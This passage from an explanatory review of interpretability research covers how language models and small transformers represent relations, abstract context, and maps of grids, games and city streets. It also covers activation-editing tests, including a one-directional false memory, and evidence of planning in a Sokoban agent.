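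The researchers did the same with real activations. They measured the difference vector between two prompts that put Daisy at opposite ends of a family, then added it to Alice's row and subtracted it from Carol's. The model answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged roles. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine instead multiplies its codes for structure and content, so a difference measured on Daisy would still contain Daisy's code and would not work for Alice.

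Addition worked in most settings but was unreliable for places arranged east to west, north to south or front to back. Qin and colleagues suspect that later tokens hold copies of the original roles, which conflict with the edited rows. The experiment also can't test equivalences, because swapping the first and last items leaves the relations unchanged.

### Links or locations

Neither experiment answers the first section's question of whether a model places Carol two generations below Alice as it reads or combines the two links only when asked. Qin and colleagues call the first strategy prospective composition, which they liken to path integration, and the second retrospective composition. With Alice at 0, a model using prospective composition would place Beth at −1 and Carol at −2.

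To distinguish the two possibilities, the researchers used two prompts that differ only in the first relation. They copied the rows for the second "has daughter" through "Carol" from one prompt into the other. Both prompts state that Beth's daughter is Carol, so the change should make no difference if those rows contain only that link. If they contain Carol's location, that location should transfer to the other prompt.

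| | Beth's generation | Carol's generation | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." | −1 | −2 | granddaughter |
| Donor: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." | +1 | 0 | sister |
| Mosaic, if the rows hold a link | −1 | −2, worked out when asked | granddaughter |
| Mosaic, if the rows hold a location | −1 | 0, taken from the donor | sister |

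The models' answers generally matched the original prompt, as expected if the models store links. This held in most settings and models, and it is the best evidence so far on how a language model represents relations it has just read. The representation works mainly like a graph, although each name and role combine in a regular, additive way.

Family trees produced the clearest exceptions. When the researchers swapped the original and donor prompts, so that the original had "Alice has mother Beth", Gemma-3-27B's answers to two of four questions followed the donor's two-step relation. Its answer to another two-step question followed the original, even though the mosaic was the same. The swap also disrupted its answer to the fourth question, about Beth and Carol, even though their relation is identical in both prompts.

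A stored location could explain both the two donor-like answers and the disruption, while a leftover copy of the donor's first link could explain only the answers. In this mosaic, Beth would be at +1 and Carol at −2, three generations apart, which is too far for a mother and daughter. The model may therefore hold links and locations at once. Llama-3.1-70B also gave some donor-like answers. Qin and colleagues don't know why a model relies on locations for some questions and not others.

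Plots of Llama-3.1-70B's activations also suggest that it has both kinds of information. At the second relation word, such as "daughter", the activations depended on both relations. At "Carol", they seemed to depend mainly on the latest relation. A probe trained at the relation word might therefore decode that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model answers from a coordinate map.

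### A false memory that works in one direction

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model with this organisation has to find Beth's role from her name, follow a link to another role, and find the name bound to that role. Since attention matches queries against keys and returns values, the first lookup needs names in the keys and roles in the values, and the last lookup needs the reverse.

Qin and colleagues tested this by removing names from selected keys and values, replacing each key or value with its average over 100 prompts that had the same relations but different names. The models could still answer when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later layers. They failed with the reverse arrangement, as the proposed order of lookups predicts.

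The researchers then removed names from more and more of the remaining keys and values. Gemma-3-27B could still answer yes-or-no questions with names left in 0.7 to 5.5 percent of these in 13 of the 14 settings, and in 11.4 percent for gene networks. The keys and values that kept names were spread across many layers, so no single layer or attention head holds the family tree.

Next, the researchers used these sites to plant a false memory. At "Alice", they replaced the values that return a name from a role with the values for "Daisy". When asked who Alice's daughter was, the model still answered "Beth", because the keys that led from Alice's name to her role were unchanged. But when asked who Beth's mother was, it answered "Daisy", so its two answers could not both belong to one consistent family tree.

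An edit can thus change the model's answer to one question without changing its answer to the reverse question. Yes-or-no questions did not show this split, because a model can answer them by comparing roles without retrieving a name. Replacing Alice's keys with Daisy's made the model answer yes both when asked whether Beth's mother was Daisy and when asked whether Daisy's daughter was Beth.

The few sites that survived are enough to answer the questions, but the model doesn't depend on them alone. At some stages of the removal, the surviving sites and all the others could each support correct answers when tested separately. Some edits also had unexpected effects, mostly in orderings, possibly because untouched copies still held the old information. Deleting a fact from the sites a search finds may therefore leave a working copy elsewhere.

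### How far the result extends

The graph has only three people and two links. A network with dozens of layers can easily follow two links, so computing coordinates in advance would help little. It might help more with a chain of twenty links, because a model that answers immediately has a limited number of layers in which to follow them. Gemma-31B's poor accuracy on questions of up to six steps, described in the previous section, suggests that it did not switch to coordinates there.

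The mosaics also require a model that can do the task, because the model's answers are the measurement. Results for the smallest models are therefore hard to interpret. The prompts were much more regular than ordinary text, with single-token names and a fixed layout so that rows from different prompts would line up.

The larger limitation of these experiments is that the models could not write intermediate steps. When a model writes "Beth is Carol's mother, so Alice is her grandmother", the second link becomes a stated fact that the model can retrieve when generating later tokens. Qin and colleagues point out that building a map and reasoning over it then become hard to separate, because the model may reorganise the map as it writes.

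### Measuring abstraction

Neuroscientists have studied a similar separation between structure and content in recordings from people and monkeys, using measures from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a variable's code as abstract if a linear decoder trained to read the variable in some conditions also works in conditions it wasn't trained on.

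Suppose that two words, X and Y, can each appear in context 1 or 2. There are three measures:

- **Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP).** Train a decoder to distinguish the contexts using only X, then test it on Y.
- **Parallelism score.** Compute the change in activation from context 1 to context 2 for each word, then take the cosine between the two changes.
- **Shattering dimensionality.** Average a linear decoder's accuracy over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups.

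The first of these is the held-out test from the word grid in the first section, applied to contexts instead of rows. Two noise-free arrangements show how the measures differ:

| | Four corners of a square | Four perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Context decodable when training includes both words | Yes | Yes |
| CCGP for context | 100% | 50%, or chance |
| Parallelism score for context | 1 | 0 |
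| Equal splits that a linear decoder can separate | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A decoder can transfer what it learned when the four conditions form a square, and it can learn any rule about them when their vectors are perpendicular. However, Bernardi and colleagues show that bending the square out of its plane can make all three splits separable while keeping CCGP high. An abstract code therefore doesn't have to be perfectly additive.

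### Recordings from the human hippocampus

Courellis and collaborators (2024) applied these measures to people who had electrodes in their brains to monitor epilepsy. *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025) describes the experiment in detail. Patients saw one of four images and pressed left or right, earning 25 or 5 cents for a correct press. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct button for all four images reversed without warning. After one mistake, a patient who understood this could infer that the hidden context had changed and respond correctly to the other three images, while a patient who had learned each image separately would have to relearn all four.

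The 17 patients completed 42 sessions, and the analysis includes 36 of them. The researchers classified these sessions by whether the patient answered correctly more often than chance on the first new image after the initial mistake. They recorded 2,694 neurons, 494 of them in the hippocampus. That is only about 14 hippocampal neurons per session, so studying the whole population requires combining neurons from different patients.

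Of the brain areas recorded, only the hippocampus represented several task variables in an abstract format at once, and only in sessions where patients made the inference. In those sessions, a decoder for context generalised across conditions, but the context code was absent on error trials. Some patients began to make the inference only after an experimenter explained the rule, and their hippocampal geometry resembled that of patients who had worked out the rule themselves.

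The monkeys in the earlier study had abstract codes in two prefrontal areas as well as the hippocampus. *The shape of our thoughts*, a summary by the team that ran the human study, notes that those monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings, so the earlier study could not show how such codes emerge. The human study could compare sessions before and after learning, but it didn't change any neural activity, so the geometry may help people infer the context, or it may appear because they have already inferred it.

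### The same task for language models

Zeng and Wang (2026) turned this task into text in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. They replaced the images with made-up words such as "baf" and "zir" and listed all the earlier trials in the prompt. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 open-weight models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and compared the models with 41 online participants.

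Only 16.2 percent of the models' sessions met the criterion for inference, and larger models met it more often. In the sessions that met it, accuracy recovered to about 80 percent on the first new word after a switch, compared with more than 90 percent for people. The comparison with people is uneven because the analysis dropped human participants whose overall accuracy was below 80 percent. The feedback also differed, since the models' prompt showed the correct response and its reward after each trial and so contained no record of the models' mistakes.

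The table gives the scores for the hidden context, measured before and after the model read the current word:

| | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Before the word: decoding accuracy | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Before the word: CCGP | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Before the word: parallelism score | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| After the word: decoding accuracy | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| After the word: CCGP | 0.58 | 0.67 |
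| After the word: parallelism score | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Sessions with inference had higher scores throughout, and after the word appeared, the gap was largest in the later layers. But in the first two rows, context was already easy to decode, in a form that generalised well, even in sessions where the model failed to use it. In the hippocampus, by contrast, an abstract context code was present before the image appeared only in sessions with inference. So a high CCGP in a language model doesn't show that the model will act on the variable.

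Model size may also explain part of the difference between the two groups of sessions. Zeng and Wang pooled sessions from all the models, and larger models made the inference more often and tended to have clearer context codes. Comparing sessions within each model would control for model size.

### Training the geometry directly

Zeng and Wang also changed the models, which was not possible with the brains in the human study. They first fine-tuned the models on other sequences from the same task. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 percent, and the parallelism score for context rose from 0.48 to 0.64. Practice therefore improves both, but this result doesn't show that one causes the other.

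The second intervention trained only the geometry, with no training to predict the next word. It rewarded the models for making the change in activation between contexts parallel across conditions, and likewise for the changes between responses and between rewards. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2 percent, and accuracy on the first new word after a switch rose from 45 to 63 percent. Training the later layers raised that accuracy by 21 percentage points, the middle layers by 17, and the early layers by 5, though the early-layer gain was statistically uncertain.

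The second result is decent evidence that changing the geometry can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that parallelism itself helps. To compute the reward, the researchers had to sort trials by the true context and the correct response, so the training also gave the models information about both. A comparison that used the same labels to separate the contexts, without making the changes parallel, would show how much the parallelism contributes.

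### Whether the two lines of work agree

Both lines of work indicate that a model can represent an abstract variable separately from the items it applies to. If the additive formula for names and roles held exactly, the representations would form a parallelogram, the parallelism score for roles would be 1, and a decoder trained on some names would work on others. The context codes that Zeng and Wang measured are much less regular, with a score of 0.55 after the word even in successful sessions. Qin and colleagues judged additivity by the models' answers and didn't report these scores, so it is unclear whether their rows are closer to a true parallelogram.

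Abstract geometry doesn't show whether a system stores relations as links or as locations. A context with two values has no layout beyond the direction from one to the other, so neither the hippocampal recordings nor the text version can show whether a system places many items in a coordinate system. Parallel codes in both are compatible with the graph that Qin and colleagues found.

The results differ on timing. In the family task, models mostly combined two links only after the question appeared. In the reversal task, they had already combined evidence from earlier trials into a code for the context by the time the next word appeared. This may be because the context affects every later response, while most of the relations implied by a family tree are never asked about. If so, models may compute a summary in advance when later responses are likely to depend on it, and in those cases researchers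 would have a better chance of finding it before any question is asked.

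## When sequence training yields a world model and when it yields shortcuts

Keeping a running summary of the past helps a network if many of its later predictions depend on it. Random walks make such a summary useful because the next step can go anywhere the layout allows. Efficient routes may not, because their regularities can be enough to predict most turns. Experiments with grids, board games and city streets mostly support this idea, but they also show that a network can predict almost perfectly with a poor map, and that a network with a good map can still fail to track its position.

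### Random walks and shortest paths

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three networks on text describing walks through four-by-four grids, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". All three used the architecture of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter language model. Every grid had new place names, so memorising one layout did not help.

The foraging network learned to predict random walks of 120 steps. The tour network received a route that visits each of 16 places once, then had to output the shortest path between two of them. The fine-tuned network was the tour network trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in place of the tours.

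| Network | Accuracy on inputs like its training data | Accuracy on five-by-five grids |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Over 96% after 30 steps | 98.3% of next steps |
| Tour | 100% | 3.6% of paths from edge to edge |
| Fine-tuned | Over 97% | 78% of paths from edge to edge, 42.2% of all paths |

The last column compares single steps with whole paths, which are harder. But at 98.3 percent accuracy per step, a five-step path would succeed about 92 percent of the time, so path length alone doesn't explain the tour network's failure. That network also scored zero whenever its context was longer or shorter than the tours.

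In the foraging network, a linear probe for a place's coordinates improved from an R² of 0.15 in layer 1 to about 0.93 in layer 8, and the directions for the two coordinates were nearly perpendicular. In the last two layers, places with the same available moves clustered together instead, so the four central places, where every move is possible, formed a single cluster. The tour network had nearly identical activations for places that mirror each other across the grid's horizontal midline. Baumgartner and colleagues reported the coordinate probe only for the foraging network.

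Baumgartner and colleagues tested at which layer the network stops needing the direction words. They set the activations of all past direction words to zero at the input to one layer, leaving the place names and the final direction word unchanged. The foraging network then had to complete a loop, for example by naming the starting place after steps north, west, south and east. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, its accuracy was near zero when they zeroed the activations at early layers and 100 percent from layer 8 on. In the tour and fine-tuned networks, accuracy recovered only gradually over all 12 layers.

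By layer 8, the foraging network has moved the information it needs out of the direction words. The probe suggests that the network now holds coordinates, but the ablation can't confirm this, because the place names it left intact could equally hold a list of links, such as "cd is east of ab". Zeroed activations also never occur in normal operation. The comparison with the other two networks is imperfect too, since they had to write whole paths rather than complete loops.

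Another experiment comes closer to the test that the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine suggests, which is whether a direction word has the same effect everywhere. The researchers copied the first attention layer's output for a direction word from one walk into another. In 97.4 percent of trials, the network then moved in the copied direction from its current place. The early layers therefore hold a general instruction to move, but the experiment doesn't show how later layers update the position.

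The foraging network's accuracy also depended on how much of the walk it had read. It was perfect after two or three steps, fell to 71 percent at around 11, and recovered to over 96 percent beyond 30. At first the network favoured going back the way it came, which is always legal. Baumgartner and colleagues think it switches from this shortcut to a map. Missing information may explain part of the dip, because after 11 steps much of the grid is unvisited and the text hasn't revealed all its edges.

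This is good evidence that training affects the method a network learns, but the networks differed in what they had to predict as well as in their data. Only the foraging network had to predict the walks. The others received them as context and learned only to write paths. The fine-tuned network was given many random walks and still depended on direction words, so seeing random walks may matter less than having to predict them.

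### What an optimal prediction depends on

With a simpler random walk, one can work out exactly what the best possible predictor must keep track of. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers trained on walks that must end at a fixed point after 20 steps. Let u = x + y and v = x − y, so that every step changes both by 1, up or down. If the walker has to return to its start and has τ steps left, the probability of a step that changes u by Δu and v by Δv is

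¼ (1 − uΔu/τ)(1 − vΔv/τ).

After eight steps, a walker two squares to the right of the start goes left with probability 0.34 and right with probability 0.17. After two steps, the probabilities at the same square are 0.31 and 0.20. They depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps taken, so the order of the earlier moves does not matter.

The transformers learned an efficient way to compute both. Their first attention layer averages all the moves so far with nearly equal weight, and opposite moves contribute opposite vectors. For "right, right, up", the average movement is two-thirds of a step right and one-third of a step up. A separate signal encodes the time, t. The average movement (x/t and y/t) and log t together accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variance in the activations after this layer.

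These coordinates contain more information than predicting the next step requires. In one version, obstacles left the same two moves available, with the same probabilities, at three different positions, yet the transformers still represented those positions differently. Later layers converted the coordinates into next-step probabilities, and in those layers networks trained on different versions became much less alike.

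The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted just as well. Probes could decode the same coordinates from these networks, but the coordinates were mixed with other information instead of being held in a separate stage. So the statistics of the walk determine what a good predictor has to track, while the architecture influences how easy that information is to find. The training contexts were only eight moves long and the study didn't test generalisation, so it can't show that these coordinates help a network in an unfamiliar world.

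### A city learned from sentences

A network can also learn a layout from statements about pairs of places. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, invented a city 100 kilometres across with 1,024 places. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. The city has 523,776 pairs of places, but two coordinates per place, or 2,048 numbers, determine the answer for every pair, so storing coordinates is far more compact than storing each answer separately.

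After training on 80 percent of the pairs, the model predicted the rest with an average error of 0.11 percent for distance and 0.79 percent for bearing. A nonlinear probe located places it hadn't trained on to within 1.2 kilometres on average, compared with 39 kilometres for the original model. The correlation between distances in the activations and distances in the city was about 0.9. This is better evidence of map-like geometry because it doesn't depend on a flexible probe.

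The model then trained on shortest routes along named roads. For 200 of the places, the training data included routes to and from other places but none between any two of the 200. The model gave exactly the right route for 83.63 percent of those pairs. But when Xia and colleagues forced it onto a different road partway through a route, the next road it chose was valid only 11.85 percent of the time. When they changed only the distance travelled, the next road was valid 58.79 percent of the time.

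A probe could accurately track the model's position along routes the model generated. The model also recovered better at junctions where training routes often turned. It seems to have learned the positions of places well, but the roads mainly where its training routes used them. Xia and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so they can't say whether the model uses its coordinates to choose a road.

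### Othello and the right way to label a disc

The best-known example of a world model learned from sequences comes from Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on 20 million games of Othello. It received only lists of moves, such as "D3, E3", and learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The researchers could decode the contents of the board's 64 squares from its activations, and editing this internal board changed the moves it predicted.

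The original Othello-GPT study needed a nonlinear probe to read the board well. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that a linear probe works if it looks for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when ms = 1 and white when ms = −1, so its color is not a linear function of m and s.

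No linear score am + bs + c can be positive for black and negative for white, even though m and s together determine the color. The scores of the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. The scores of the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2c, so c would also have to be negative.

In 2024, the researcher jylin04 and colleagues described the way the network computes its board as a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. Each heuristic might apply to only a few squares, such as a rule for when a move at D3 flips the disc at D4. This doesn't conflict with the edits, since a network can assemble a usable board from many local rules. However, that board might be wrong in unusual games that the rules don't cover.

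Another question is whether the board is just a list of separate facts. A linear probe uses 192 directions, one for each square in each of three states (mine, theirs or empty). Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that shares information among them. Its score for square s having contents c is

rₛᵀ B f_c,

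where rₛ is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the contents, and B is a matrix that the probe computes linearly from the activation. The product pairs squares with contents much as the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine pairs positions with items.

This probe reached 99 percent accuracy with 56,582 weights, against 98,304 for the linear probe. But a third of the linear probe's weights are redundant, because only the differences between the three scores for a square matter. Without the redundant weights, the linear probe would need 65,536, so this probe really uses only about 14 percent fewer. The learned vectors for the squares are more interesting, because a plot of them shows the order of the board's rows and columns.

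Lee and colleagues then edited the network's internal representation of what was on particular squares and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Edits based on either probe left almost no errors. They tried a range of edit strengths for each test position, so the result shows that some strength works for a given position, but not that the same strength works for all of them. It is still strong evidence that the network uses its internal board to predict moves. But because both kinds of edit worked, the experiment doesn't show that the network builds the board from separate codes for squares and contents.

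### Sudoku in rows, columns and boxes

Changing the labels was enough to reveal the Othello board, but in Sudoku the natural unit may be wrong too. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. It completed 97.5 percent of new grids correctly. They then trained probes on its activation just after the clues:

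| What the probe looks for | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which digit is in a given cell | 80% |
| Which digits could legally go in a given cell | 100% |
| Whether a digit is already in a given row, column or box | 100% |

Knowing which digits each row, column and box contains is enough to work out which digits are still possible in an empty cell, but it doesn't always show where the existing digits are. A 5 in row 1, column 1 and another in row 2, column 4 occupy the same rows, columns and boxes as 5s in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1. The network doesn't need to tell these cases apart to apply the rules to the remaining cells.

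The probes for possible digits suggest that the network builds its information about each cell from information about the cell's row, column and box. Suppose a cell's probe direction for a digit is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for its row, column and box. The directions for two cells that share one of the three would then have a cosine of 1/3, and those for two cells that share a row and a box would have a cosine of 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and almost zero for cells that share nothing.

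To test whether the network uses this code, they altered its activation as if a digit were already in the target cell's row, column and box. The network's score for placing that digit in the cell fell sharply, and its top choice changed in about 99 percent of cases. The same edit also had a sizeable effect in the first layers, before a stable code appears, so part of the effect may not be specific to the code.

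The network does have some units for single cells in its final layer, where 91 neurons each respond when only one digit is possible in a particular cell. Such a neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for that cell. The network then picks the correct digit because earlier layers have already ranked it first. Attention can also retrieve the digits on the board from the activations of the clues.

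A researcher who had tried only the first kind of probe might have concluded that the network had an 80 percent accurate picture of the board, but that figure would have reflected the researcher's way of describing the board rather than the network's. Probing for what the rules require is a better starting point than probing for how the board looks to a person.

### Taxi routes and the map they imply

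In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's outputs fit any consistent map, instead of probing its internals. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns. They trained some networks on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some on random walks.

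Their tests count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1 percent.

- **Compression** checks two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction** checks routes that reach different states. Recall is the share of continuations legal after only one route that the network also accepts after only that one.

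| Training routes | Legal top prediction | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid trips with 10% random detours | Valid trips with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | Almost 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | Almost 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

Legal predictions are weak evidence of a map because different situations often allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. Two boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up on one of them, so only a long continuation can show whether a model distinguishes them.

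Mistakes are similarly hard to see on familiar routes. A network that has learned which turns usually follow one another between two districts may never need to track its exact location. When a detour takes it off those routes, it has to choose its next turn without the knowledge of the streets it needs.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 trips from the random-walk network. Whenever a trip included an impossible turn, their program added a street that would allow it. The resulting map had streets pointing the wrong way and crossing over others. As a control, they put random errors into correct trips at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map was much cleaner.

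Differences in data and network size confound the comparison of training routes. The random-walk network had 4.7 billion tokens of data, while the shortest-route network had only 120 million and was much smaller. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network trained on routes with traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had over a third as much data, yet did about as badly as the shortest-route network.

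The compression test is also very strict, because a single unlikely turn in any of its 30 sampled continuations counts as failure. If each continuation had 40 turns and the network wrongly rejected one turn in 2,000, independently of the others, it would pass only about 55 percent of the time. A score of 0.50 could therefore come from a bad map or from rare mistakes in using a good one.

### A good map and a lost driver

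In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activations of the same networks. They took the average activation at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per intersection. To test whether a network relies on these vectors, they used them to replace its current position with one near the destination, then checked whether it made the turn that leads from the new position to the destination.

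| | Shortest | Shortest, with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Correct next intersection decoded for a given turn | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections where changing the position usually worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |

So the random-walk network has an accurate map and uses it. The networks trained on shortest routes mostly track the direction of the destination. Changing their internal code for that direction still steered them, with a typical error of around 25 degrees. In the random-walk network, removing this code left almost every turn legal but cut the share of long trips that reached their destination from 94 to 23 percent.

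Beckmann and colleagues traced the random-walk network's illegal turns mainly to errors in tracking its current intersection. The vectors for more than 4,500 intersections share 1,600 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the vector for another can dominate, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This happens most when the network has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of ordinary routes and 5.4 percent of the test trips, but produced 57.4 percent of the test's illegal outcomes.

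This also suggests why the map drawn from the network's trips looked so strange. If the network confuses two distant intersections and continues from the wrong one, the drawing program has to add a nonexistent street to connect them. The random errors in the control each changed one turn and left the rest of the trip unchanged, so they wouldn't produce the same pattern.

Beckmann and colleagues decoded the correct shared intersection from both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the compression test. The network made its mistakes later, during the continuations. Adding the correct position to the network's activations after every move raised its compression score from 0.524 to 0.691 and its success with detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

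This is strong evidence against the conclusion that the random-walk network has no coherent map. But a network that often loses track of its position is still unreliable, and this one failed many tests even when given its position. The original conclusion also still holds for the networks trained on shortest routes.

### Learning a new task about the same world

A world model should also help a network learn new tasks, as knowing a city's layout helps a taxi driver who switches to delivering parcels. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with what they call an inductive bias probe. They invent many small tasks in which the correct answer, 0 or 1, depends only on the state of the world. They fine-tune the network separately on each task and compare its answers on new inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same answer, and inputs with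 different states should often get different ones. They score each property from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1.

A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict legal moves gave the first model no advantage in learning other facts about the board.

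Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict simulated orbits, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, but recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

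That comparison is uneven because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but very little about that mass can be inferred from its orbit, since the mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration. The simulation also left out the pull between planets, so a planet's mass couldn't be inferred from its effect on the others. In principle it could be inferred from the star's wobble, but the data recorded positions in steps of about 0.014 astronomical units, and Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005. The transformer may therefore have had no way to learn the planets' masses. Missing masses don't explain everything, however, because the force should still have fallen with the square of the distance along each orbit.

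Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello networks tended to give similar answers for boards with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. They interpret this as the network using a shortcut in place of the true board state.

The taxi network shows that such grouping can exist alongside a full map. Its vectors for intersections with the same legal turns were similar, but it could still distinguish the intersections. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the grouping makes the network more reliable, since it will usually still make a legal turn if it confuses two such intersections. During training, a smaller version of the network learned which turns were legal before it learned to distinguish individual intersections.

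This may also explain why fine-tuning results for Othello were poor even though edits to Othello-GPT's board succeeded. In Baumgartner and colleagues' foraging network, the coordinates were clearest in the middle layers, and the last layers grouped places by their available moves. If Othello networks are organised the same way, fine-tuning that starts from the final layer's output would pick up the legal moves most easily, even if there were an accurate board a few layers earlier. Attaching the new task to a middle layer would test this explanation.

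## How networks use internal maps to plan

A network can have an accurate map and still not plan with it. The taxi network trained on random walks usually reached its destination, but it could have done so by learning which turn to take for each pair of location and destination, without representing the streets in between. To tell whether a network plans, researchers need to know what it computes about later steps before it takes the first one.

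### A habit, a cached prediction and a plan

Three quite different systems can choose the same first step. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) adapts a test from human experiments that distinguishes between them. The lobby of a building opens onto rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains 50 dollars. Anyone who has tried both routes should choose room 2.

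A system that acts from habit stores only which action to take, such as "in the lobby, take room 2". A system that uses cached predictions, such as the successor representation, stores where each choice ends up and looks up how much money is there now. A system that plans works through the doors one at a time when it has to choose.

The difference appears when something changes far from the lobby. Suppose the system starts in room 3, walks on to room 5 and finds 100 dollars there. Or suppose the money stays put, but the system discovers that room 3 now opens into room 6 and room 4 into room 5. In both cases it should switch to room 1:

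| System | After the money changes | After the doors change |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Room 2 (wrong) | Room 2 (wrong) |
| Cached prediction | Room 1 | Room 2 (wrong) |
| Plan | Room 1 | Room 1 |

A system that relearned its predictions before returning to the lobby would pass both of these tests without planning at the moment of choice. Results from language models are even harder to interpret, because the whole story is in the prompt and the model has no old habit about this building to overcome.

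A network's activations can give more direct evidence of planning than its behavior. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. An agent acting from habit needs to represent only its first action, and one using a cached prediction may represent its destination without the route. If an agent is planning, researchers should find intermediate steps in its activations, see the network revise them when they don't reach the goal, and be able to change the first action by editing a later step.

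The edits are stronger evidence than decoding future moves, because a powerful enough probe could sometimes compute those moves from a representation of the board.

### Replay and forward sweeps in the hippocampus

Neuroscientists have looked for evidence of planning in the order in which place cells fire. When a rat rests or sleeps, the cells for successive places on a path can fire in sequence within a fraction of a second, which researchers call replay. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish found that when rats paused at a fork in a maze, cells for the places ahead fired in sequence, first along one arm and then along the other. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found that before a rat set off for a remembered goal, the sequences often matched the path it was about to take.

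These sequences look like candidate plans, but replay also runs backwards and covers paths the animal isn't about to take. Some replay may store memories or update cached predictions. Experimenters have impaired rats' choices by interrupting the bursts of activity in which replay occurs. This removes every replayed path at once, whereas a researcher can change a single step in an artificial network.

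### Reading and changing a Sokoban plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game well. It learned from rewards alone, without a simulator of the game. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, arranged in the same grid as the board.

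Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the agent would step onto a given square again, and from which direction. They trained another to predict whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Each probe received only the network's 32 numbers for that square and had 160 weights, far too few to solve a level. Both did much better than probes that received the visible contents of the square or its immediate surroundings, so the network must have brought information from the rest of the board to each square.

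The probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

To test whether the agent followed these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the first move of the long route to one square. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

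| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

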